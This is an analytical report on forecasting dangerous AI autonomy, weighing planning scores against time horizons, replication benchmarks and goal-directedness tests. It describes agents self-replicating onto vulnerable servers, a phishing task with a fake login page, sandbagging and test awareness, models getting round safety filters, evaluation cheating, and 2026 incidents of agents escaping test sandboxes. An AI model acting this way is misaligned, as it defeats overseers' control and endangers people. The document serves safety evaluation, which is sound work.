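The next table pairs planning scores from Corrêa and colleagues with METR's horizons on its original 170 tasks. Except for GPT-3.5's, the dates and horizons appear in *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that lists METR's results.

| Model | Released | Planning problems solved (of 360) | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0 | less than GPT-4's 5.4 minutes |
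| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 157 | 27 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 161 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 205 | 2.3 hours |

A rank correlation compares the order of the models on the two measures. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Every model has the same rank in both columns, so each *d* is zero and *ρ* is 1, the highest possible value.

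Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 233 and 245 problems. METR published their horizons after it changed its tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the other models' horizons. Even so, if both models have longer horizons than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation for all six models is between 0.77 and 1, whatever the order of the top three.

Release date puts the four models in the same order as the planning test does, so it predicts their horizons just as well. The odds of four models falling into exactly the same order by chance, 1 in 24, are therefore the wrong comparison. Epoch AI gives this warning about METR's horizons in particular, because they run from GPT-2 to recent models, and models that far apart in time will rank alike on almost any benchmark. Across the benchmarks Epoch AI compared, the median rank correlation was 0.73, and it was still 0.68 for pairs from different categories,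 such as mathematics and programming. A planning test would have to do clearly better than that to be of special interest.

Comparing changes instead of levels reduces the effect of the shared trend. From DeepSeek-R1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the planning score rose by four problems and the horizon by about half a doubling. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5, the score rose by 44 problems and the horizon by 1.8 doublings. The larger gain in planning came with the larger gain in horizon, as the hypothesis predicts, but with only two changes to compare, this would happen half the time by chance.

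A model that breaks the trend of newer models planning better is more informative than several that follow it. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek-R1, and solved only 20 planning problems. If its time horizon were well below 27 minutes, the planning score would have predicted it better than the release date. METR's list of updates has no entry for GPT-4.1.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a possible counterexample. The October 2024 version had a horizon of about 30 minutes, slightly longer than DeepSeek-R1's, although it didn't reason at length before answering. Corrêa and colleagues didn't test it, but models that answer without long reasoning have generally done badly on hard formal planning, as GPT-4.1 did. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have solved a few dozen problems at most, it would have trailed DeepSeek-R1 by more than 100 problems despite having nearly the same horizon.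 Agents could then reach a 30-minute horizon without much of the skill that these problems measure.

### Whether planning rose first

To measure how far planning leads agent performance, we have to choose a level of each and compare the dates when models first reached them. The table compares the date when a model first solved half of the problems in a planning test with April 2025, when o3 became the first model with a time horizon of more than an hour on METR's original tasks.

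| Planning test | Model that solved at least half | Date | Compared with the one-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench, 3 to 5 blocks, ordinary names | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 9 months earlier |
| PlanBench, misleading names | o1-preview | September 2024 | 7 months earlier |
| 360 competition-style problems, ordinary names | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 4 months later |
| 360 competition-style problems, random names | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 7 months later |

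These dates are the latest possible ones, because researchers didn't test every model. An earlier model may have solved half of the PlanBench problems, and o3 might have solved half of the 360 harder problems. Even with this uncertainty, planning led agent performance on the easy tests but did not clearly lead it on the hard ones.

The length of the lead therefore depends mostly on how difficult the test is. Someone could show that planning comes first by choosing small Blocksworld problems, or the household plans that judges already preferred to human ones in January 2022, and could show the opposite by choosing problems with hundreds of blocks. To prevent this, a forecaster has to fix both levels in advance. The published data are too sparse to check whether the same delay repeats.

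Planning and agent performance both improved within one generation when reasoning models arrived. The same change in training apparently caused both gains, so planning scores look less like an early indicator here. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested 20 older models on 160 formal planning problems, and the best, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote valid plans for about 17%. DeepSeek-R1 then solved 157 of the 360 harder problems in January 2025. Around the same time, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from 9 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 41 minutes for o1 in December.

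The order in which the curves sped up is not safe evidence that one leads the other. As Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability*, a higher score usually means a better model, but equal differences in score needn't mean equal differences in ability. If hours of time horizon measured ability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it, since the estimate rose from about five hours to about 12. Stretching the scale unevenly changes where a curve seems to speed up.

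Lewis also notes that people design benchmarks to distinguish the models of their time, so two measures can speed up together because of how researchers built the tests. This could happen with a planning benchmark and a set of agent tasks if both get harder problems every year. It is safer to compare the dates when models pass a fixed level than to compare slopes, because stretching the scale doesn't change those dates.

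### Isolating decomposition

A proper study would run one planning test on every model with a time-horizon estimate and test whether the planning score improves predictions for models left out of the fit. The main obstacle is the small number of models. After controlling for general capability, a correlation of 0.7 between planning and agent performance would take about 15 models to detect with 80% probability at the 5% significance level. A correlation of 0.5 would take about 30, and one of 0.3 about 86. METR (2026) had estimates for only 33 models on its original tasks. Models from the same company also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 33 independent cases would.

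Such a study could therefore detect a strong effect but not a modest one. The planning test would also have to predict performance better than existing benchmark scores do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a set of notes on Epoch's method, reports that a single benchmark typically explained 62% of the variation in METR's horizons, less than the combined index did. Some single benchmarks did better than the index, but each comparison covered at most 13 models, so the difference was probably noise. If a planning test beat the index on a dozen models, noise would be a likely explanation there too.

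Comparing pairs of models with similar general capability could give an answer sooner. Ten such pairs would be better evidence than another dozen models that follow the trend. For example, o4-mini scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's index and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.0, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet METR's estimated time horizon is 1.3 hours for o4-mini, about twice the 40 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro. (METR tested the June version, which was presumably no worse.) General capability doesn't explain this difference, so the cause must be something else, possibly just noise in METR's estimates. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 of the 360 planning problems. If o4-mini solved many more, that would support the planning score as a predictor, while a similar or lower number would count against it.

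Past data could also mislead because decomposition may matter more as tasks get longer. Cotra argues that a one-hour task, such as fixing a single bug, is almost impossible to divide among several people because each action depends on everything before it. A month-long software project is much easier to divide, and a project that takes several years of work nearly always has to be divided. If most large projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to complete projects of any size, with some of them managing the others and assigning the pieces.

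Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly among workers who never see the whole might itself be a two-month task. In that case, decomposition would be the hard part of long projects. Even if *c* is close to zero for models with horizons of minutes or hours, it might not be for models with horizons of weeks. A tracker should therefore estimate *c* separately for short and long tasks, and keep checking it as horizons grow.

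### What forecasters use instead

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, doesn't use a planning score. Its original model used METR's time horizons to predict when an automated coder would arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead thought this method had huge weaknesses (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed about how fast the horizon trend would steepen.

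They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In their simplest model, the uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. On these estimates, the uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

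The forecast changed again within three months, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that METR used an internal index that combines many tests, most of them with clear goals and checkable results. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about test difficulty. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

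Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The table shows the results of several of their methods.

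| What they extrapolate | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste (judging which experiments are worth doing) | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Software research speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

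Research taste is the closest of these to goal decomposition, since it includes choosing subgoals. Lifland and colleagues assume a current level of research taste, without testing models for it, and project it forward at the recent rate of AI progress. A good test of how models break down research goals could replace that assumption, which may be the most useful role for a decomposition score in current forecasting.

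The group's forecasts were too fast on one measure and too slow on another within the same year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. By November, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario.

Uplift is closer to the outcome forecasters care about, but measuring it gives them less warning, since agents can't speed up anyone's work until they are already useful. Uplift is also hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In the simple model, starting from an uplift of 4 instead of 2 moves the automated coder's predicted arrival forward to September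 2027, and starting from 1.2 delays it to May 2029. A planning test's result at least wouldn't depend on what staff believed about their own productivity. However, nobody knows what planning score an automated coder would need, and the same problem with time horizons led Lifland and colleagues to look beyond them.

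## Choosing the skills that warn of dangerous autonomy

Nobody has a series of past cases of dangerous autonomy on which to base a statistical forecast, so evaluators test precursor skills, which are abilities a system needs before it can do something more consequential. If a skill is necessary for a dangerous task, a system without it can't do the task. Having the skill is much weaker evidence that a system can do the task, because it may lack other skills the task requires. The most useful precursor is one that models acquire late, but early enough to leave time for a response.

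### The candidates

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities, of which long-horizon planning is the closest to goal decomposition. A model with this skill can make plans with many interdependent steps in many fields, including unfamiliar ones, and adapt them to obstacles or adversaries without relying heavily on trial and error. This is broader than what chatbot tests of decomposition usually measure, because a written plan for a dinner party doesn't show what the model would do if the shop were closed.

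The list from Shevlane and colleagues also includes building AI systems, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being trained, tested or used) and self-proliferation, which covers escaping from a computer, earning money and running copies. They expect the riskiest cases to combine several capabilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) discusses five in detail: deception, situational awareness, power seeking, autonomous replication and agency. It has no separate heading for planning.

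METR's early work centered on replication. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) define "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a system's ability to make money, turn it into computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and switch to another approach when a strategy fails, all without help. They chose these abilities because a system that can run thousands of copies of itself outside human control is much harder to set limits on, whatever it does next.

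METR's time horizon is a more general candidate. An attack or a business that would take a skilled person several weeks probably needs an agent that can finish tasks of that length, whatever the subject. The automation of AI research is worth watching because it can shorten the warning that every other indicator gives, even if the system doing the research isn't dangerous. If progress runs 1.7 times as fast as before, as Lifland and colleagues estimated in November, 12 months of warning shrinks to about seven.

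A system can have these abilities without using them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring goal-directedness separately, as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal.

### What stopped the first agents

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. The simplest was to find a password in a file system. One of the hardest was to trick a student, who had agreed to take part, into revealing a university login. The tasks were easier than full replication, so an agent capable of replication should have passed most or all of them. The agents completed nine of the 48 runs and partly completed three. The nine successes came from only four tasks, such as looking up a figure on Wikipedia.

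The paper's summary of results says that the agents often proposed plausible plans and carried out many individual steps, but its list of limitations includes implausible plans, repetitive loops, invented results, wrong diagnoses of errors and poor understanding of their own situation. By a rough count of the one-line notes on the 36 failed runs, the agent got stuck or repeated itself in about 13, and about seven look like faults of decomposition, such as a missing step or a poorly delegated subtask. This fits METR's later labels, in which planning also accounted for a minority of failures.

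The login task shows why the categories are hard to separate. One GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions across more than a dozen subtasks. It planned to research the student, write a message, build a fake login page and put the page online. Someone grading only this outline would have found little wrong with it. But when the agent delegated the research to another copy of the model, it didn't mention the university, and the copy researched a different person with the same name. The fake page was unconvincing, and the run ended in a loop on a hosting company's website.

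Agents often left out essential information when they delegated, apparently without taking into account that the other agent couldn't see it. To divide a job among agents, a model has to track what information each one has, so decomposition depends on a modest form of situational awareness. Testing a chatbot by having it write a list for a human reader wouldn't detect this weakness, because people can supply the missing information.

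Other developers ran similar tests, including OpenAI, whose tasks for GPT-4o included loading an open language model on a cloud account and building a service that passes requests to OpenAI's models. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o completed some substeps but scored 0% on the full replication tasks in 100 trials. If its true success rate had been 3%, it would have failed all 100 trials about 5% of the time, so the true rate was probably below 3%.

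Google DeepMind's 2024 tests of Gemini 1.0 had a similar form. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tasks included starting a machine on Google's cloud, installing the open model Mistral-7B on it and setting up a simple web-browsing agent. Pan and colleagues say DeepMind and OpenAI concluded that their models could complete only a few of the key subtasks, mainly because of limits in creativity, planning, problem-solving and persistence. If the two companies were right, planning was one of the skills holding models back in 2024.

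### The disputed self-replication study

Pan and colleagues disagreed with that diagnosis. They built agents from 32 open models and told each one to start a working copy of itself on another machine, with ten attempts per model. Eleven of the agents succeeded at least once. A model with 32 billion parameters had the highest success rate, 70%, and a model with only 14 billion succeeded in 30% of its attempts.

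These results seem to conflict with GPT-4o's 0% at least partly because the tasks differed in important ways. The second machine was a container (an isolated software environment) on the same physical server, and the prompt supplied the login details for requesting it. The agent's files included scripts for starting the model, so it could copy a setup that already worked. Pan and colleagues blame the earlier failures on weak elicitation, which may be partly right. Their scaffold instructed the model to list what was missing and plan three steps ahead, so it prompted some of the planning that the study observed. The study is good evidence that an agent can easily copy a model when it already has access to a suitable machine, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent could get that access against resistance.

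Its records of the agents' plans are more interesting for a decomposition score. In one successful run, Qwen2.5-72B began with a vague three-step plan to get an access token, start the container, then check the container and replicate inside it. Over 32 rounds of action, the model added detail as it found which files and scripts were available. Pan and colleagues drew the finished plans from the successful runs as trees, which averaged 30.5 nodes.

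A grader who saw only the opening plan would probably have given it a low mark, even though the run succeeded. The same model also solved only 40% of Debnath and colleagues' small planning problems with random names. Neither the initial plan nor the formal score would have been a good warning of that success. The tree diagrams cover only successful runs, so they can't show whether better decomposition leads to replication. Failed runs might have had equally elaborate trees.

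Pan and colleagues also compared replication success with scores on LiveBench, a general benchmark. Success had a correlation of 0.694 with the average score, 0.709 with language and 0.695 with coding. With 32 models, the 95% interval around the first figure runs from about 0.46 to 0.84, so the differences among the three are too small to be meaningful. General capability predicted replication about as well as any component. LiveBench has no separate planning score, so the comparison can't show whether one would have improved the prediction.

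### From simplified tasks to copying between machines

RepliBench, a benchmark from AISI, divides replication into tasks such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%.

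The top five models were best at obtaining money and computing power, but had trouble copying themselves onto the machines and keeping access to them. A forecaster who saw only the 60% average would not have known which tasks the models still struggled with.

Models' ability to complete long tasks rose at about the same time, and neither series clearly led the other. In late 2023, the best models almost never completed AISI's software tasks that take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time.

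*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, May 2026) went further than both earlier sets of tests. Three open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) each broke into a vulnerable server, copied its own weights and scaffold there, and started a working replica. The replicas then repeated the process against new targets, in a chain three machines long. The smallest model had 27 billion parameters.

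The main advance over the 2025 study was that the agents had to gain access by themselves. The servers were vulnerable by design, and real ones are often better defended. Still, METR's 2023 task of installing an open model on a rented machine would presumably be easy for an agent that can do this. Those 12 tasks can no longer rule out replication as they did for GPT-4, and a new test with the same purpose would need targets with active defenses.

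### Why the scarcest skill should be the most informative

Suppose replication needs five skills, and an agent succeeds at them with probabilities 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If the results are independent, its overall chance of success is the product of the five probabilities, or about 0.15. The table shows how this overall chance changes as the individual probabilities change. All the numbers are invented.

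| Change | Overall success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| One skill rises from 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.16 |
| All four strong skills become perfect | 0.20 |
| The weak skill rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 |
| The weak skill becomes perfect | 0.73 |

The agent's overall chance of success can't exceed its chance of success on the weakest skill, so perfecting the other four would still leave it failing 80% of the time. A forecaster should therefore pay most attention to the weakest skill. Improving a skill that models already have adds little, even if the score on that skill rises a lot. GPT-4o's results are consistent with this, since it completed some substeps but no full tasks.

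This argument favors tracking decomposition if planning is still the obstacle for models, and counts against it if they can already plan well enough. The evidence from 2023 to 2026 mostly points to other obstacles: recovering from errors, then keeping access to machines, then getting into them without help. But the calculation also depends on assumptions that don't hold for real systems.

The skills aren't independent, since a model that is good at one is usually good at the others. Without the assumption of independence, the same five probabilities allow any overall success rate from zero to 0.20. At the upper limit, the strong skills fail only on runs where the weakest one also fails, so improving them adds nothing and the weakest skill matters even more. But dependence can also make that skill less distinctive as an indicator. Suppose a new model doubles the odds of success at all five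 skills. Overall success rises from 0.15 to 0.28, mostly because the weakest skill rises from 0.2 to 0.33. A general capability index would rise at the same time, and a forecaster could use it without knowing which skill was weakest.

An agent may not need the scarce skill if it can get the same result another way. If an independent route works half the time, the chance of getting past the obstacle rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and overall success rises to 0.44 with no improvement in the original skill. Stealing a model's weights is one example. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left it out of their definition because someone might leak or steal the weights first, and the weights of an open-weight model are already public. An indicator based on how hard the theft is would stay low even after the obstacle had disappeared.

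Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user can supply a capability the model lacks, or the model can outsource it to crowdworkers or other AI systems. A person who opens a bank account for an agent gets it past the identity check, perhaps without knowing what the account is for. In the example, a helper who reliably supplied the weak skill would raise success to 0.73. Testers should therefore report results with and without help at each step, because the size of the difference would show which kinds of help to watch for.

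Repeated attempts weaken the argument further. If each attempt has a 15% chance of success, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 80% of the time. A low success rate can therefore give little protection if failures have little consequence and nobody notices them.

Finding the scarcest skill is also harder than the arithmetic suggests, because the RepliBench tasks are simplified versions of real actions. One skill may look easier than another only because its test is easier. For example, passing a simulated identity check doesn't show that a real bank would accept the application. Before ranking the skills, a tester would have to compare each task with its real counterpart, as METR does when it times people on its tasks.

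### Ability, tendency and opportunity

An agent able to replicate might never try, or might try and find no way out of its environment. Shevlane and colleagues separate what a model can do from its propensity to do harm. They advise treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment (the pursuit of goals that its developers didn't intend). Following a similar logic in their tests, Kinniment and colleagues had an overseer replace an agent's refusals with a sentence agreeing to continue. The run described above had ten such refusals, about 6% of the agent's actions.

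Everitt and colleagues tried to measure the tendency to pursue a goal without confusing it with ability. They first tested a model on the separate parts of a task, then calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. Goal-directedness compares this with its actual performance:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of ability − random).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimeters, and full use of the model's measured ability would give 17.4. If its towers average 16.6, its goal-directedness is its gain over random choice divided by the gain it was capable of, which is 1.6 / 2.4, or 0.67. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

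The experiments tested eight models from early 2025 or before on tasks with three to five blocks of unknown height. Each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so a careful builder would measure every block several times. Every model took fewer measurements when building a tower than when its only task was to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, then took one per block. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Telling a model to try hard helped only a little.

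This matters for decomposition because the models' logs nearly always included the right approach, which was to measure the blocks and then compare arrangements, but the models did too little measuring. They would have scored close to the maximum on decomposition while still performing poorly. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge the reverse problem, that bad planning will look like a lack of goal-directedness if a model can't work out how the subtasks fit together. Goal-directedness scores therefore need a decomposition test beside them, which may be one of the better uses for such a test.

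The models ranked in roughly the same order on the four main tasks, so the measure may capture something stable. But all the tasks involved blocks, and the study left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies. It also measured only how models pursued a goal given in the prompt. Loss of control is more likely to involve a model overriding limits to reach a goal, or pursuing one that nobody gave it.

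*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds internal evidence by using probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to look for the model's beliefs about its surroundings and its plans for several steps ahead. If probes can recover plans reliably, testers could check whether an agent acts on its plan even when its written reasoning omits that plan. This would help because an agent may not follow the decomposition it states.

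Other researchers give agents a reason to replicate without telling them to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) placed 21 agents in realistic working environments and found that the risk of self-replication was widespread but depended heavily on context. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harsher version, in which an agent must keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shuts down parts of it to reclaim resources.

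AISI, however, had found no evidence by December 2025 of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. The findings may be compatible, because an agent that has to keep a service running has an ordinary reason to start another copy, as a human engineer might. Copying becomes dangerous when the agent continues after reaching a quota or being told to stop, so researchers should count those cases separately from routine copying.

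Results on tendency also change with the setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Later that month, AISI found in its own simulations that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. Both results can be right, so a single score for tendency would be misleading. A forecaster needs to know which temptations and restrictions the test included.

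Even a weak tendency can matter if the model has enough opportunities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task and showed no sign of an independent goal. At a rate of 0.01%, ten million completions would contain 1,000 such cases. Most would presumably be minor, but more users and longer runs create more opportunities for them to occur.

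### When the model knows it is in a test

Situational awareness differs from the other candidates because it can make their scores unreliable. A model that recognizes a test could get a low score by hiding an ability or behaving better than usual.

This awareness is easy to demonstrate. In April 2026, AISI reported on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that it had placed in a sandbox (an environment meant to be closed off from other systems). The agent worked out AISI's name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. Asking a chatbot to plan a project would not have tested this skill.

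There is less evidence that models use such knowledge to hide what they can do. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its earlier tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming on purpose, though a few noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model did so and its monitors didn't detect it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at controlling the content of its written reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

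A decomposition score can be distorted in the same way. A model could write a worse plan in a test than it would follow in use, and a written plan is easier to fake than working software. Testers can reduce the problem by taking goals from real use, varying the format and comparing the plans with what the same model does as an agent. A low score deserves less trust as models' situational awareness improves, because it could come from a model that is hiding the skill rather than one that lacks it.

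### Which precursor would have given notice of the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents escaped environments where developers and AISI were testing them and took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. These were not cases of lasting autonomy, but they are the closest thing forecasters have to the outcome they are trying to predict, so it is useful to check which measures had changed beforehand.

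Cybersecurity ability had given warning of dangerous autonomy. By the end of May, AISI had introduced a benchmark for container escapes, reported a significant improvement by Claude Mythos Preview on simulated multi-step attacks, and found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling faster than before. On July 21 it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, a warning about models' tendencies rather than their abilities. AISI published these findings before disclosing its own incident, though the behavior may have started earlier. The findings did not predict a date or a particular model, but together they showed that agents were becoming able to break out and were already breaking the rules of tests.

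The ability to automate AI research would have been a poor warning sign, since agents could evidently cause this kind of trouble long before they could replace a researcher. OpenAI judged that none of its three GPT-5.6 models reached its High level for AI self-improvement. In September, after the incidents had come to light, Anthropic still rated Mythos 5.1 well below its human researchers, and METR's outside testing was consistent with that rating.

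General long-task ability and decomposition probably contributed, since an agent has to combine many steps to do anything sustained. But both were high in many models by then. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, could solve about as many formal planning problems as the best specialized planners. A high planning score therefore would not have shown which models would overstep, or when.

The responses suggest what the people closest to the incidents saw as the weak points. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, monitoring of complete runs and alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use. AISI changed the security of its test environments. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures. These measures mostly concern opportunity and tendency, which a chatbot planning test doesn't cover.

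### Where decomposition ranks

Tests of the separate parts of replication have the best evidence behind them. They relate most directly to the outcome, and models have gone from near-total failure on them in 2023 to making working copies across several machines in 2026. The tests need constant updating and real defenses, because the tasks that once ruled out replication are now too easy. Even then, AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a perfect RepliBench score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to.

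The most important individual skill to track is gaining and keeping access to computers. It accounted for the difference between the 2025 and 2026 replication results, and it improved visibly before AISI disclosed its incident. Time horizons come next because they combine planning, execution and recovery, and cover many more models than the replication tests do, though they don't show what an agent would do with its ability. Measures of tendency are less mature and vary with the setting, but forecasters still need them. Situational awareness needs tracking alongside all of these to check whether the other results are trustworthy.

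Goal decomposition ranks below them as a warning of dangerous autonomy. A system that has to work out its own steps probably needs it, but nobody has shown that a separate score for it predicts replication. Models with modest planning scores have already copied themselves when they had access. By the scarcest-skill argument, further gains in ordinary planning should now add little to the risk.

That could change for projects lasting weeks or months, where Cotra expects dividing the work to be difficult in itself. It could also change when somebody is trying to stop the agent, a condition that Shevlane and colleagues include in long-horizon planning but most decomposition tests leave out. A safer test could use a harmless goal, such as keeping a small charity's website online for a year on a fixed budget. After each plan, the tester would close an account, withdraw a supplier or change a rule,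 then ask for a new plan. The model would be scored on whether it found another permitted route, passed the right information to whoever had to act, and stopped when no permitted route was left.

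## Setting warning thresholds and reading the result

A test score works as a warning only if someone has decided beforehand what to do when it reaches a particular value. To choose that value, a forecaster picks a level of ability that would be unacceptable without new safeguards, estimates how long the safeguards would take, and sets the threshold low enough that they can be ready before chatbots reach that level. This requires knowing how fast the score rises. No decomposition score has a known growth rate yet, so time horizons have to serve as the example.

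### Placing the threshold

Write *L* for the level of concern, *R* for the time needed to respond and *d* for the doubling time of the measure. Then

threshold = *L* / 2^(*R*/*d*).

Suppose the level of concern is a task of 160 hours, about a working month. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours in METR's November tests, so reaching that level would take 2.6 more doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that would take about nine months, until August 2027. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would take about 18 months, until May 2028.

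The starting figure is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler found that it could be off by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the August date by about four months, to April 2027 or January 2028. A cautious forecaster can allow for this by dividing the threshold by 2.3.

| Time needed to respond | Threshold, doubling every 3.6 months | With error margin | Threshold, doubling every 7 months | With error margin |
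|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 90 hours | 39 hours | 119 hours | 52 hours |
| 6 months | 50 hours | 22 hours | 88 hours | 38 hours |
| 12 months | 16 hours | 7 hours | 49 hours | 21 hours |

Public models, at 27 hours, have already passed four of these 12 thresholds. Someone who can respond in three months still has time under either trend. Someone who needs a year is already late if the fast trend is right, but still has time if the slow one is right, unless the 27-hour figure is much too low.

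The response time starts when the ability appears, so it includes the wait for the next test and the time spent debating what the result means. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). On the fast trend, horizons grow 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. A company that tests every six months and then needs six months to build safeguards should use the 12-month row.

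The 50% success rate is also a choice, and a poor one for harms that need only one success. If METR's curve has the same slope as it did for GPT-5, a model with a 27-hour horizon would finish a 160-hour task about 19% of the time. If a 10% chance of finishing that task were dangerous enough, a model would reach it with a 50% horizon of about 10 hours, which METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded in February. These figures extrapolate the curve well beyond the tasks it was fitted to, so I wouldn't rely on their exact values.

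### What the extrapolation assumes

The dates assume that horizons keep doubling at a constant rate. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, while AI's growing share of AI research could make growth faster. Gradual acceleration would barely change the dates over so short a range. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, agents would reach a 160-hour horizon less than a month earlier. Starting with the wrong doubling time is a much bigger risk.

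The calculation also treats each doubling as equally hard, which Nguyen and Fithian found untrue for some short tasks. They recommend checking this assumption again whenever a benchmark adds longer tasks. Such a check would take 16,000 hours of skilled work if it timed two people on each of 50 tasks of 160 hours.

Even a correct forecast of the horizon might not apply to a month of ordinary work. METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real jobs and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

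A warning threshold needs to be justified by the particular harm it is meant to predict. In 2026, agents escaped from test environments before any public model had a measured horizon near 160 hours. A forecaster using a 160-hour threshold to predict such escapes would have missed them, even with an accurate trend line.

### What the companies treat as a warning

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published policies that tie safeguards to levels of ability, but their closest equivalents to an autonomy threshold differ a good deal.

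| Company | Measures closest to autonomy or planning | What a crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automation of AI research | Security, monitoring and alignment projects, and outside review of heavily redacted risk reports; a commitment to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, with High and Critical levels | At High, no deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk; at Critical, safeguards during development as well |
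| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels, with early-warning tests | A mitigation plan, mainly for security and deployment |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a research threshold that is met if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The policy has no threshold for planning or time horizons.

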